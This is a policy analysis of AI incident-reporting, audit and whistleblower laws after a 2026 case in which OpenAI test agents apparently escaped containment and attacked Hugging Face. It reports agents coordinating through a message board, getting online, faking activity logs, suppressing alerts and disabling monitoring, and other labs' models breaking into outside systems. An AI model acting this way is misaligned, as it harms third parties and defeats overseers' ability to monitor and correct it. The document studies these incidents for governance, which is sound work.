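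Such a report might well not have prevented anything. A report filed in June would have described agents leaving each other messages and getting online, with no mention of Hugging Face. OpenAI's own responders saw some of this activity and let testing continue, and a state official with less expertise would probably have done no better.

The duty to report might have mattered more inside OpenAI. Someone preparing a report on July 7 would have had to ask what else the company knew about these agents, and might have found the team that saw the message board in May. OpenAI has since conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". SB 1047's reporting period would have started once a developer knew enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred, which is a better rule than letting a company wait until it is sure.

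### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, so it couldn't have applied in July. It will give developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 defined a safety incident much as SB 1047 did and would probably have covered the attack. The amended act follows SB 53 closely, and if it includes the injury condition, the result in New York would be the same as in California.

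Illinois is harder to judge. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes Illinois's law as similar to California's, which suggests that the attack wouldn't have qualified there either. But SB 53's late amendments show that similar laws can differ in a few important words, and Illinois's deadline may differ too. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that Illinois is also the first state to require outside safety auditors. These auditors might learn of an incident that the developer didn't have to report.

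The case for coverage is strongest under European Union law. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report "serious incidents" to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Act's Code of Practice gives them two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment. If OpenAI became aware of its models' role on July 20, the five-day deadline would have fallen on July 25.

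It's unclear whether stolen credentials and copied data qualify as a serious incident under the Act, which defines one by its results, including "serious harm to property". It's also unclear whether the Act covers the main model involved, a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, because the Act's duties mostly concern models on the European market. The case for applying the Act is stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved. Even if the Act applied, the Commission couldn't have fined OpenAI in July, because it gained its enforcement powers only on August 2.

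### A two-month-old intrusion into an Australian portal

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, so the attack became public quickly regardless of what the law required. Disclosure was slower in Australia, where OpenAI's models gained access in June to a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew of this in August and told the Australian government on September 10.

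Depending on the exact dates, between 32 and 91 days passed before OpenAI knew about the incident, and it took another 10 to 40 days to tell the government. No reporting deadline would have shortened the first delay, because a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. Even an immediate report in August would have come too late to warn Hugging Face.

A reporting law can fix the second delay. A 15-day limit would have made a difference if OpenAI found out before August 26, and a 48-hour limit would have made a difference if it found out on any day in August. With earlier notice, the government could have used those weeks to check the portal and close whatever gap the models had used. Companies need some time to confirm what happened, but a first notice can be a few sentences long.

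SB 53 wouldn't have helped here even with a shorter deadline and a broader definition. It requires developers to report to California, and it doesn't list foreign governments among the bodies that may receive a report. OpenAI had promised in July to notify the owners of affected services directly. For an intrusion like this one, where the victim is on another continent, a legal duty to notify the victim would be more useful than a duty to notify a California state office.

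### What became public without a duty to report

By the time of the August hearing, Anthropic had disclosed incidents of its own. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at the company, testified that the Hugging Face attack had prompted it to review 141,000 of its test logs. CalMatters' transcript of the hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), records her account of three cases in which a test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet. The models got into the systems of real organizations, which they treated as part of the exercise. Anthropic halted the tests and notified the organizations.

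Anthropic's review is the best evidence from 2026 that news of one incident can lead a company to find others. The review depended on OpenAI's public disclosure. If OpenAI had told only Hugging Face and, confidentially, the state of California, Anthropic might have had no reason to reread its logs. A state office could also prompt such reviews by circulating a description of an incident without names, but SB 53 doesn't require it to do so promptly.

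Meta also disclosed that its models had hacked real systems during testing, Axios reports. A day before its announcement about Hugging Face, OpenAI revealed that another unreleased model had escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In November, the company told CBS News that the problem had been "identified by every major AI lab".

These voluntary disclosures were more informative than anything SB 53 would have required, since the public could read them. But the companies decided what to disclose. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a May incident that the company hadn't disclosed, in which agents had hijacked a German website. KQED noted in July that Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and others had revealed no containment failures but might still have had some. Meta later disclosed a containment failure.

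Nobody outside the companies can say how many incidents remain unknown. California sued OpenAI on November 16 over the Hugging Face attack, which Attorney General Rob Bonta called "only one of 80 known incidents" when he announced the lawsuit, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Without a common definition of an incident, it is hard to tell whether 80 is a lot, or whether one company looks worse than another only because it searched harder for incidents.

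### Where to set the threshold

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and OpenAI opposed it, but after the summer both called for a stronger SB 53. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to propose ways to make "a range of loss-of-control incidents" reportable. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes the resulting recommendations, which would expand incident reporting and let the state order an emergency shutdown of a model. Legislators can introduce bills when they return on December 7.

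OpenAI has offered more specific wording. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it wants developers to monitor models in training and testing for behavior that could defeat another organization's security and expose its confidential data. OpenAI described this as a duty to monitor, but legislators could also use this wording to define which events a developer must report. The next table compares it with other possible reporting triggers.

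| Trigger for a report | OpenAI's warning signs in May | Hugging Face | Anthropic's three cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, injury or catastrophic harm | No | No | No |
| OpenAI's wording | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |
| Any unauthorized entry into an outsider's systems | No | Yes | Yes |
| Any escape from a closed test environment | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |

A definition can easily miss an important incident. A rule about escapes might not cover Anthropic's cases, because the environment was already online by mistake and the models didn't break out. OpenAI's wording might not cover them either if the models saw no confidential information. A rule about entering someone else's systems without permission covers the attacks by both companies' models, and it is fairly easy to apply because it doesn't require an estimate of catastrophic risk.

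That rule would still not cover the signs OpenAI saw in May, which were the most useful for preventing the attack. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses because they can learn the same lessons from them as from accidents, with much less harm. An agent that gets online and does nothing harmful has found the same security gap as one that goes on to attack a company.

The objection to collecting near misses is that there may be far too many of them. Even the rare evasions that Anthropic found in Mythos 5.1 could number up to 100,000 in a billion monitored completions. If the state received 100,000 reports and had staff to investigate 200, picking them at random would give it a 0.2% chance of investigating a given serious case.

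Banking shows that raising the penalty for failing to report can make reports less useful. American banks must report suspicious transactions or face penalties, so they file millions of reports a year, most of which lead to no further action. The economist Előd Takáts models this problem in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011). Investigators use a bank's reports to identify the most suspicious transactions. If the fine for missing a case is high enough, the bank reports everything to be safe, and its reports no longer distinguish suspicious transactions from the rest.

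Over-reporting is a poor argument against requiring developers to report attacks on outsiders. If each of Bonta's 80 incidents had produced a report, a small office could have read them all. There would be too many reports only if developers had to report every minor violation inside their own systems.

A law could therefore require a developer to tell the victim and the state within 48 hours when a model enters someone else's systems. Near misses could go in a periodic summary that gives the number of each type and describes the most serious. California already receives summaries of internal risk assessments every three months, so it could add near misses to those without creating a new process. The state would see whether escapes were becoming more frequent, and would still have time to read the urgent reports.

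Any reporting threshold based on discovery also gives developers a reason not to look for incidents. Anthropic found its three cases because it chose to read 141,000 logs. Under a stricter law, it would have been required to report all three and might have faced lawsuits, while a competitor that never checked its logs would have had nothing to report. OpenAI's proposed monitoring duty would reduce this problem, provided that someone other than the developer can judge whether the monitoring is adequate.

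## Whether disclosures can be checked

A developer that reports on the safety of its own models chooses which tests to run, which results to publish and how to describe them. Even an honest report can mislead, because people who have worked on a model for months tend to test for the failures they have already thought of. A careless developer can also mislead readers without stating anything false, by picking easy tests and leaving out bad results.

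An unchecked report is weak evidence that a developer is careful. Suppose half of all developers are careful and half are careless. Careful developers publish a clean report 95% of the time, and careless ones publish one 80% of the time by choosing their own tests. A clean report should then raise a reader's estimate that the developer is careful from 50% to only about 54%. If an outsider chose the tests, and careless developers could pass them only 20% of the time, a clean report should raise the estimate to about 83%.

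In November 2025, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation pointed out that California's SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, tips from whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group was arguing for a stronger federal law, but its description fits the statute. The experts who advised Governor Newsom before SB 53 had also warned that transparency alone was not enough. They cited the tobacco industry to show that companies can distort what the public believes even when good evidence exists.

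### What outside investigators could examine at OpenAI

An auditor can read a company's records or take its own measurements, and measuring can reveal far more. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests for years because their software detected the tests. Researchers at West Virginia University found much higher emissions in 2014 by driving the cars on ordinary roads. AI models that detect signs of an evaluation create a similar problem, so an auditor who only repeats the developer's tests may get the same misleading results.

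METR and Redwood Research did much more than repeat tests when they investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI let the two groups study what its agents had done, and the groups discovered the faked activity logs, which no reader of a system card could have found. But Mission Local reports that OpenAI let them study only 18 days of activity, from June 26 to July 13. They also agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how well its safeguards worked, how far its security had failed, or how effectively it investigated and fixed the problem.

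The investigators studied an 18-day period that began about a month after an OpenAI team noticed the agents' message board and ended a week before the company linked its agents to Hugging Face. The security team decided to let testing resume on July 5, within that period, but this decision was part of OpenAI's response, which the investigators had agreed not to judge. So they could explain what the agents did, but not why the company failed to stop them.

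The narrow scope may have helped the investigators get access, since OpenAI faced possible lawsuits and its lawyers might have refused anyone who planned to assign blame. The investigators also published their findings within about five weeks of OpenAI's first announcement and disclosed the limits they had accepted. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that they had done "a good job" but had said almost nothing about OpenAI's organizational failures. Someone who hears only that independent experts investigated the attack could easily assume that they had cleared OpenAI's management, which they never examined.

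### Who chooses the auditor and who pays

The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, citing NBC Los Angeles, reports that OpenAI said it had commissioned the independent report. That may mean only that OpenAI invited the investigators. METR has said it doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to their models. Even an unpaid evaluator needs the company's goodwill to be invited back, which gives it some reason to accept restrictions or soften its conclusions.

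An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that how auditors are chosen, paid and checked strongly affects whether they report truthfully. Industrial plants there had to hire and pay their own pollution auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes changing the rules for a random group of plants. The researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had a sample of their readings re-measured. Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard. The researchers made all these changes together, so the result doesn't show how much payment mattered by itself. Judging whether a model is safe is also much harder than measuring smoke, so a lenient AI auditor could more easily defend leniency as professional judgment.

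Illinois will require annual outside audits from 2028. Required audits have a clear advantage over voluntary ones, because a company can't skip them in a bad year. But auditors who visit once a year can miss a problem that develops quickly. The warning signs at OpenAI lasted about 45 days before the main attack. Auditors making one two-week visit at a random time of year would have had roughly a one-in-six chance of overlapping with that period. Auditors who came later could have found the records, but only after the damage had been done.

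Two California bills from 2025 took different approaches to AI auditors. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the attorney general approve private organizations to certify AI models, and developers of certified models would have gained a defense in some injury lawsuits. This would give developers a reason to seek certification voluntarily, but if they could choose among certifiers, it would also give certifiers a reason to be lenient. Credit-rating agencies had the same incentive before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks that created mortgage securities paid the agencies to rate them. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state and would have let the public report auditors' misconduct. A register makes it easier to identify bad auditors, but it doesn't by itself give good auditors access to a developer's systems.

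The federal FRONTIER Act would combine a yearly audit with government licensing of the auditors. Licensing could help if the government revoked the licenses of auditors who missed obvious problems. It would help less if only two or three organizations had the necessary skills, because the government would be reluctant to lose one.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies. He committed Anthropic to doing so, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. An evaluator who had been at OpenAI all year could have heard about the message board in May and asked what else the agents were doing.

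How much these evaluators see will depend on the terms. They would need access to models in training and to records of internal use, and the freedom to publish or go to a regulator without the company's permission. Both promises are voluntary, so either company could end the arrangement if it became inconvenient.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at every operating nuclear plant and limits how long each one can stay, so that they don't become too close to the staff. The industry covers most of the commission's costs through fees, but a plant can't choose or dismiss its inspectors. AI developers could fund evaluators in the same way without controlling them.

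Inspectors can miss problems even when they have permanent access to a company. In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on derivatives trades while federal examiners were working inside the bank. A Senate investigation found that the bank had kept information from the examiners, and that the examiners had failed to follow up on warning signs they did see.

Unlike bank examiners, AI evaluators also examine systems that may tamper with the evidence. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR and similar groups have told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the state's lawsuit cites OpenAI's report in October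 that agents it used internally were able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. An evaluator who finds no problems in a log therefore has to consider whether a model could have altered it. Developers could reduce this problem by copying their logs to a system that the models can't reach.

### Which employees SB 53 protects

Employees can know of a danger long before an auditor arrives, and they know which documents to ask for. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against "covered employees" who report dangers, or from using contracts or policies to stop them from reporting. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

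A covered employee can make a report if she reasonably believes that the company has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. She can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to the person who used it.

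Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. Earlier drafts had covered some contractors and unpaid advisers. The table shows how the final wording applies to a few hypothetical cases.

| Who reports, and what | To whom | Protection under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
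| A risk assessor reports a substantial catastrophic danger | Attorney general | Yes |
| A risk assessor reports the same danger | A journalist | No |
| A data-center engineer reports a danger that breaks no law | Attorney general | Probably not |
| A data-center engineer reports that the company broke its own framework | Attorney general | Probably not, but California's general whistleblower law should apply |
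| A contractor reports either problem | Attorney general | No |

California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who tells the government about what she reasonably believes to be a violation of law, and a large developer violates the law when it breaks its own framework. It is therefore too strong to call the protection an illusion. The gap in protection matters most when a company does something dangerous that no statute or framework forbids, which could happen often because no framework can anticipate everything.

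Leaving out contractors is harder to defend. Anthropic uses outside vendors, and an outside tip alerted the company that contractors were using Mythos Preview without its biology filters. Someone in a similar position who went to the attorney general would have no protection under SB 53. Legislators may have kept the covered group small to protect trade secrets, but a confidential report to an official reveals far less than a newspaper article.

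Legal protection also does little about what employees stand to lose. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize it and told them they could lose their vested shares if they refused. Kokotajlo refused to sign. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists reported it, and said it had never taken back anyone's shares. Even without such an agreement, an employee whose savings are mostly company stock has a financial reason to avoid a scandal.

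In securities cases, the US government offsets this kind of loss by paying whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects when the penalties exceed $1 million. SB 53 offers no reward. Even if it did, 30% of its maximum penalty for one violation would be $300,000, and many senior AI researchers could lose several times that amount in shares.

### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

Outsiders can tell when a promised document is missing without special access. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies' safety policies, has used this method against OpenAI at least twice.

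The more recent case concerns OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, which sets out risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI promised to assess each new model for all four risks and give it a tier from one to three, with different safeguards for each tier. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing a tier for any of them. The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI thereby broke its own framework and, as a result, SB 53.

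OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident" that it complied. It said its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and that the new document explained how its practices matched specific regulations. OpenAI had said much the same about the two documents when it published the new one.

This is a partial answer. The company assessed Astra's hacking abilities under the Preparedness Framework and gave them the highest rating, so readers could learn of that danger without a tier. But according to the Midas Project, the framework includes no assessment of loss of control, the danger that the summer's incidents had made most prominent.

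Whether OpenAI broke the law depends partly on whether it assigned the tiers privately, which outsiders can't see. If it did, it may have followed its framework, and the dispute would be about how much of the result it had to publish. If it never assigned them, it seems to have broken its own rule. The attorney general could settle this by demanding the assessments. If he sued and won, the maximum penalty would be $3 million for three releases, or $12 million if a court counted each of the 12 missing tiers separately.

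The Midas Project's earlier complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which presents the group's case, says this was the first model OpenAI had rated "High" for cyber capability. The group argues that, under the Preparedness Framework, this rating should have triggered safeguards against misaligned behavior. OpenAI disputed this and called the framework's wording ambiguous, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026).

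Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract clause against whoever drafted it, but SB 53 doesn't tell them to treat safety frameworks this way. A watchdog can also detect a missing statement more easily than a false one. If OpenAI had published a low tier for loss of control in July, the Midas Project couldn't have checked it.

### California's lawsuit

Prosecutors can demand information that a company doesn't want to disclose. California Attorney General Bonta announced an investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September 2026. At the end of that month, he served OpenAI with a subpoena, a formal demand for information (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued the company on November 16.

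The title page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a law that lets officials act against a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a whole community or a large number of people. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes the same two claims. The title page doesn't cite SB 53, but that law could still be relevant because the ban on "unlawful" practices lets the state sue over violations of other statutes.

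Bonta had good reasons to rely on older laws. The state's own emergency office had said the attack didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold. SB 53 also excuses a false statement if the company made it reasonably and in good faith. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state only has to show that a statement was likely to deceive the public.

The available remedies are broader too. Bonta wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI operates and to make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct. He is also seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. One defendant would have to commit 400 violations to equal SB 53's maximum for a single violation, but courts can count far more than that. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson under the same law and a related one, at $1,250 for each of about 240,000 deceptive communications.

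The deception claim is the most relevant to whether the public can trust disclosures. The state alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured people that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, but that it removed safeguards during testing, broke its own internal policies and continued despite evidence that its defenses were too weak. If the state proves this, it will have shown that OpenAI's published assurances were misleading and that readers could not have detected this at the time.

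OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab had found. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. His complaint has some merit, since models from Anthropic and Meta also entered other organizations' systems. Prosecutors tend to pursue the most conspicuous case, whereas an audit requirement applies to all covered companies. But similar failures elsewhere wouldn't make OpenAI's assurances true. No court has yet ruled on any of the claims.

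The state alleges that OpenAI answered its demands with "just a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. Mission Local reports that members of Congress had also demanded records, with little success.

Still, the investigation has already produced new information. The state says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which is apparently the source of Bonta's figure of 80 incidents. The public had known of only a handful. IBTimes UK notes that the admission doesn't amount to 80 confirmed cyberattacks. A court could order OpenAI to hand over the details and make its employees testify under oath, which could also settle conflicting accounts of how the company learned of the attack. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it realized it had lost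 control only after Hugging Face told it, but in the published timeline OpenAI noticed unusual activity in its own systems first.

But prosecution is slow and happens only after something has gone wrong. The state sued four months after the attack, and a trial could be years away. California also has a financial interest in the industry. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued anyway, but an attorney general might hesitate over a less famous incident.

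Even with the power to demand documents, prosecutors have to know what to ask for. Bonta's office has asked anyone with relevant information to come forward. The most useful witness might be an engineer who built or maintained OpenAI's test environment, but SB 53's whistleblower protections probably don't cover her if her job doesn't include assessing or managing risk.

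## Whether disclosure changes conduct

The fifth premise of the argument for transparency is that having to disclose changes how developers behave. If it doesn't, even an accurate disclosure that outsiders have checked makes nobody safer. Other industries have had disclosure laws for decades, so researchers have tested similar claims about restaurants, factories and mines. The evidence from AI covers about a year and is much harder to interpret.

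### How a warning leads to a change

*Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) studies American laws that make companies and public bodies publish standardized facts about risks or services. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) describes the "action cycle" through which such laws work. People notice new information, understand it and use it to make choices. The organization then has to notice that people are choosing differently, work out why, and improve. For example, a diner sees a poor hygiene grade and eats elsewhere, and the owner notices the empty tables and cleans the kitchen.

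The cycle can break at any point. Shoppers may ignore a nutrition label and keep choosing cookies by taste and price. An organization may also respond in a way that defeats the purpose of disclosure, as when a hospital that must publish its results avoids high-risk patients. Fung and his coauthors point out that disclosure gives a company less guidance than a safety standard, which specifies what the company must do. A company that loses customers after a disclosure has to guess what they want.

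Suppose a developer discovers a dangerous fault, and disclosure averts the harm only if the developer publishes a warning, someone with influence understands it, and that person gets the fault fixed in time. With invented chances of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4 for these steps, disclosure averts the harm in only 12% of cases. The table shows how this percentage changes if the chances improve.

| Improvement | Calculation | Cases averted |
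|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 | 12% |
| Publication 20 points likelier | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 | 16.8% |
| Understanding 20 points likelier | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.4 | 16% |
| Action 20 points likelier | 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 18% |
| Publication certain | 1 × 0.6 × 0.4 | 24% |

A 20-point improvement helps most at the weakest step, which here is action. A perfectly enforced publication law would double the benefit but leave 76% of cases unaffected.

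Managers can also act before anyone reads a report, because they expect it to embarrass them. Weil and his coauthors note that some chemical companies cut their pollution before the public and press had reacted to the figures. If the prospect of publication led developers to fix 20% of faults in advance, and the rest followed the cycle above, disclosure would avert 29.6% of cases. Outsiders would struggle to see most of this benefit, since a fault fixed early may never appear in a report.

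### Restaurant hygiene grades

In January 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a letter grade from their latest hygiene inspection. Inspectors had visited restaurants for years, but diners had rarely seen the results. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), compared inspections, sales tax records and hospital admissions before and after the change. Inspection scores rose by about 5%. Revenue had not varied with hygiene scores before the change, but afterwards restaurants with an A earned about 5% more than those with a B.

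Scores could have risen because inspectors became more lenient, so Jin and Leslie also looked at hospital admissions for foodborne illness, which fell by about 20% in Los Angeles relative to the rest of California. This result made the grades a well-known success, and *Full Disclosure* uses them as a model of good design.

The finding about illness has not held up well. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and added illnesses that doctors and laboratories must report. They found that a major salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the grades appeared, and that cases were already falling by 1998. That year, reported salmonella fell by 20% in Los Angeles and by 41% in neighboring Orange County, which had no grades. When the researchers applied the original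 method to other Southern California counties, as if they had just introduced grades, they found an equally large apparent effect.

In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that admissions fell in Los Angeles relative to central and northern California, but conceded that the difference from the rest of Southern California was insignificant. They suggested that the grades might also have improved restaurants in nearby counties. That could explain a small decline there, but hardly one twice as large as in Los Angeles. A better explanation is a contaminated egg ranch, which public health researchers identified as the apparent main source of the outbreak.

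The reanalysis doesn't rule out an effect of grades on health. In a working-paper version, Ho and colleagues report that better research designs lack the statistical power to detect even substantial effects, because a few outbreaks account for most hospital admissions. They didn't re-examine the findings about scores and revenue, so there is still good evidence that diners respond to grades and that restaurants earn better ones, but there isn't good evidence that fewer people fall ill. Similarly, an AI developer's scores on published safety tests could improve without any reduction in accidents.

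Presentation also affects whether people respond. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes a project with San Francisco and the review site Yelp, which began posting the city's hygiene scores. Purchase intentions for restaurants with low scores fell by 12% relative to the others. They fell by a further 9% when Yelp added an alert to the pages of the worst restaurants, although the city's findings had not changed. Restaurants that received an alert were less likely to get a second one.

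### Self-reported pollution

The US Toxics Release Inventory resembles AI disclosure laws more closely, because companies supply the information themselves. Congress created it in 1986, after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Factories must report each year how many pounds of certain chemicals they release. Many companies had never added up these quantities, so some managers learned how much their own factories polluted by preparing the reports. Reported releases of the chemicals on the original list fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999.

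Some of the reported decline in pollution was not real. The law lets companies estimate their releases, and Fung, Graham and Weil note that changes in estimating methods sometimes caused sudden drops in the reported figures. The government also had no systematic way to audit the reports.

In 2006, Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared the reports with readings from government air monitors. Large reported reductions did not always match the measured concentrations. They also checked the first digits of the reported figures. In many naturally occurring sets of numbers, about 30% begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9, a pattern called Benford's law. Figures that people make up or roughly estimate often don't follow it. The figures for lead and nitric acid didn't fit the pattern, which suggests that plants were reporting those chemicals inaccurately.

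However, Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014) used the same kind of test in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* and found that lead data became more accurate over time. The inventory probably did reduce pollution, but by less than the companies' totals suggest. Anyone who judges an AI law by the number of incidents developers report will face a similar problem, with no equivalent of an air monitor to check the figures against.

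### Mine safety records in financial reports

The best evidence that disclosure can change conduct comes from mining. After an explosion killed 29 miners at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia in April 2010, Congress required mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission to include their safety records in their financial reports. The government already published these records online, so any effect had to come from more people seeing them.

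*The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared mines owned by registered companies with other mines, before and after the law. Suppose injuries fell from 100 to 80 at the registered companies' mines and from 100 to 92 at the others. Without the law, injuries at the registered companies' mines would probably also have fallen to 92, so the law's effect would be the difference between 92 and 80, a reduction of about 13%.

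The 2016 working paper *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* estimated an 11% fall in safety citations and a 13% fall in injuries. The improvement also reduced miners' hourly output, which raised labor costs by about 0.9% of revenue. Mines owned by registered companies had followed similar trends to other mines for the previous decade. The two groups had also responded alike to a 2006 safety law that covered all mines, so public anger after a disaster doesn't seem to affect registered companies more than others.

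Investors' reactions may explain the result. Companies had to report an "imminent danger" order within four business days, and their share prices fell by an average of 0.41% when they did. Mutual funds also reduced their holdings. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* reports that overall fund ownership fell more than twice as much after a financial filing as after an order that appeared only on the government's website.

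A similar rule for AI would be cheap. A publicly traded developer could repeat its incident reports and risk ratings in its financial filings, where investors already look. The rule might work less well than in mining, though, because investors can compare injuries across hundreds of mines but have no agreed measure of how dangerous a model is.

### Confidential reports in aviation and nuclear power

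Information can also change conduct without reaching the public. In December 1974, a TWA jet approaching Washington flew into a Virginia mountain, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction about when to descend. A United crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning hadn't reached TWA.

Since 1976, pilots and others have sent accounts of errors and near misses to NASA through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes names and circulates warnings. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can punish pilots, pays for the system but doesn't run it. The FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the pilot reports them within ten days. This gives pilots a reason to report, but a developer that reports an incident to California gets no comparable protection.

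Airliners have become far safer since 1976, but nobody can say how much of this is due to the reports, partly because regulators also required airliners to carry devices that warn of approaching ground after the TWA crash. Voluntary reports can't show whether errors are becoming less frequent, since pilots may become more or less willing to report them.

In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and operators misread the situation and cut back emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power and suffered little harm. Operators at Three Mile Island made much the same error in 1979, and part of the reactor core melted. The nuclear industry then set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants, shares lessons between them and grades each one confidentially. Chief executives see how their plants compare with others, and the industry's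 insurer considers the grades when setting premiums.

Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) credits this peer pressure with improvements but describes its limits. The institute privately criticized the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. Management changed only after the federal regulator learned that operators were sleeping on duty and shut the plant down in 1987. Confidential criticism therefore seems to need the backing of a public authority to change conduct.

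### The case that mandated disclosure usually fails

*The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010) argues that requiring disclosure is an inherently flawed technique. The two legal scholars collected several hundred disclosure statutes from three states, reviewed research on whether such laws help people make decisions about loans, medical treatment and contracts, and concluded that the laws mostly fail. For a disclosure to work, legislators have to choose the right facts, companies have to present them clearly, and people have to read, understand and use them, often while facing many other disclosures. If this took ten steps, each with a 90% chance of working, the whole process would succeed only about 35% of the time.

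They also think disclosure does harm by taking the place of better laws. Legislators like disclosure because it costs the government little and seems to leave everyone free to choose. *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (2015) urges policymakers to decide which problems need a meaningful response and what kind would help.

The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* argues that critics of disclosure overreach by ignoring many cases in which it seems to work, such as mine safety. The critics mainly discuss standard forms given to inexperienced people, such as a patient choosing a treatment. Investment funds and regulators read disclosures as part of their work, so we can infer little about their behavior from evidence that borrowers ignore loan documents.

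Their worry that disclosure laws displace better ones is more relevant to AI. California's governor vetoed the stronger SB 1047 before legislators passed SB 53, so SB 53 didn't displace it. But with SB 53 in place, legislators could more easily feel that they have dealt with the problem.

### Which conditions carry over to AI

The policy brief *Transparency Policies* (Fung, Graham and colleagues, 2007) lists six conditions under which disclosure works best. AI developers meet one of these fairly well, because they can reduce many risks they learn about, for example by testing in a better sandbox. There is also an information gap that contributes to the danger, although a law can close only part of it.

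AI risk is harder to measure and communicate than the risks in restaurants or mines. According to the brief, disclosure is unlikely to work when people disagree about how to measure improvement. Restaurants are inspected regularly, and mines have injury records going back decades. AI has not caused a catastrophe, so there is no record to show which test results predict one. A summary of those results simple enough for most readers would also leave out most of the uncertainty.

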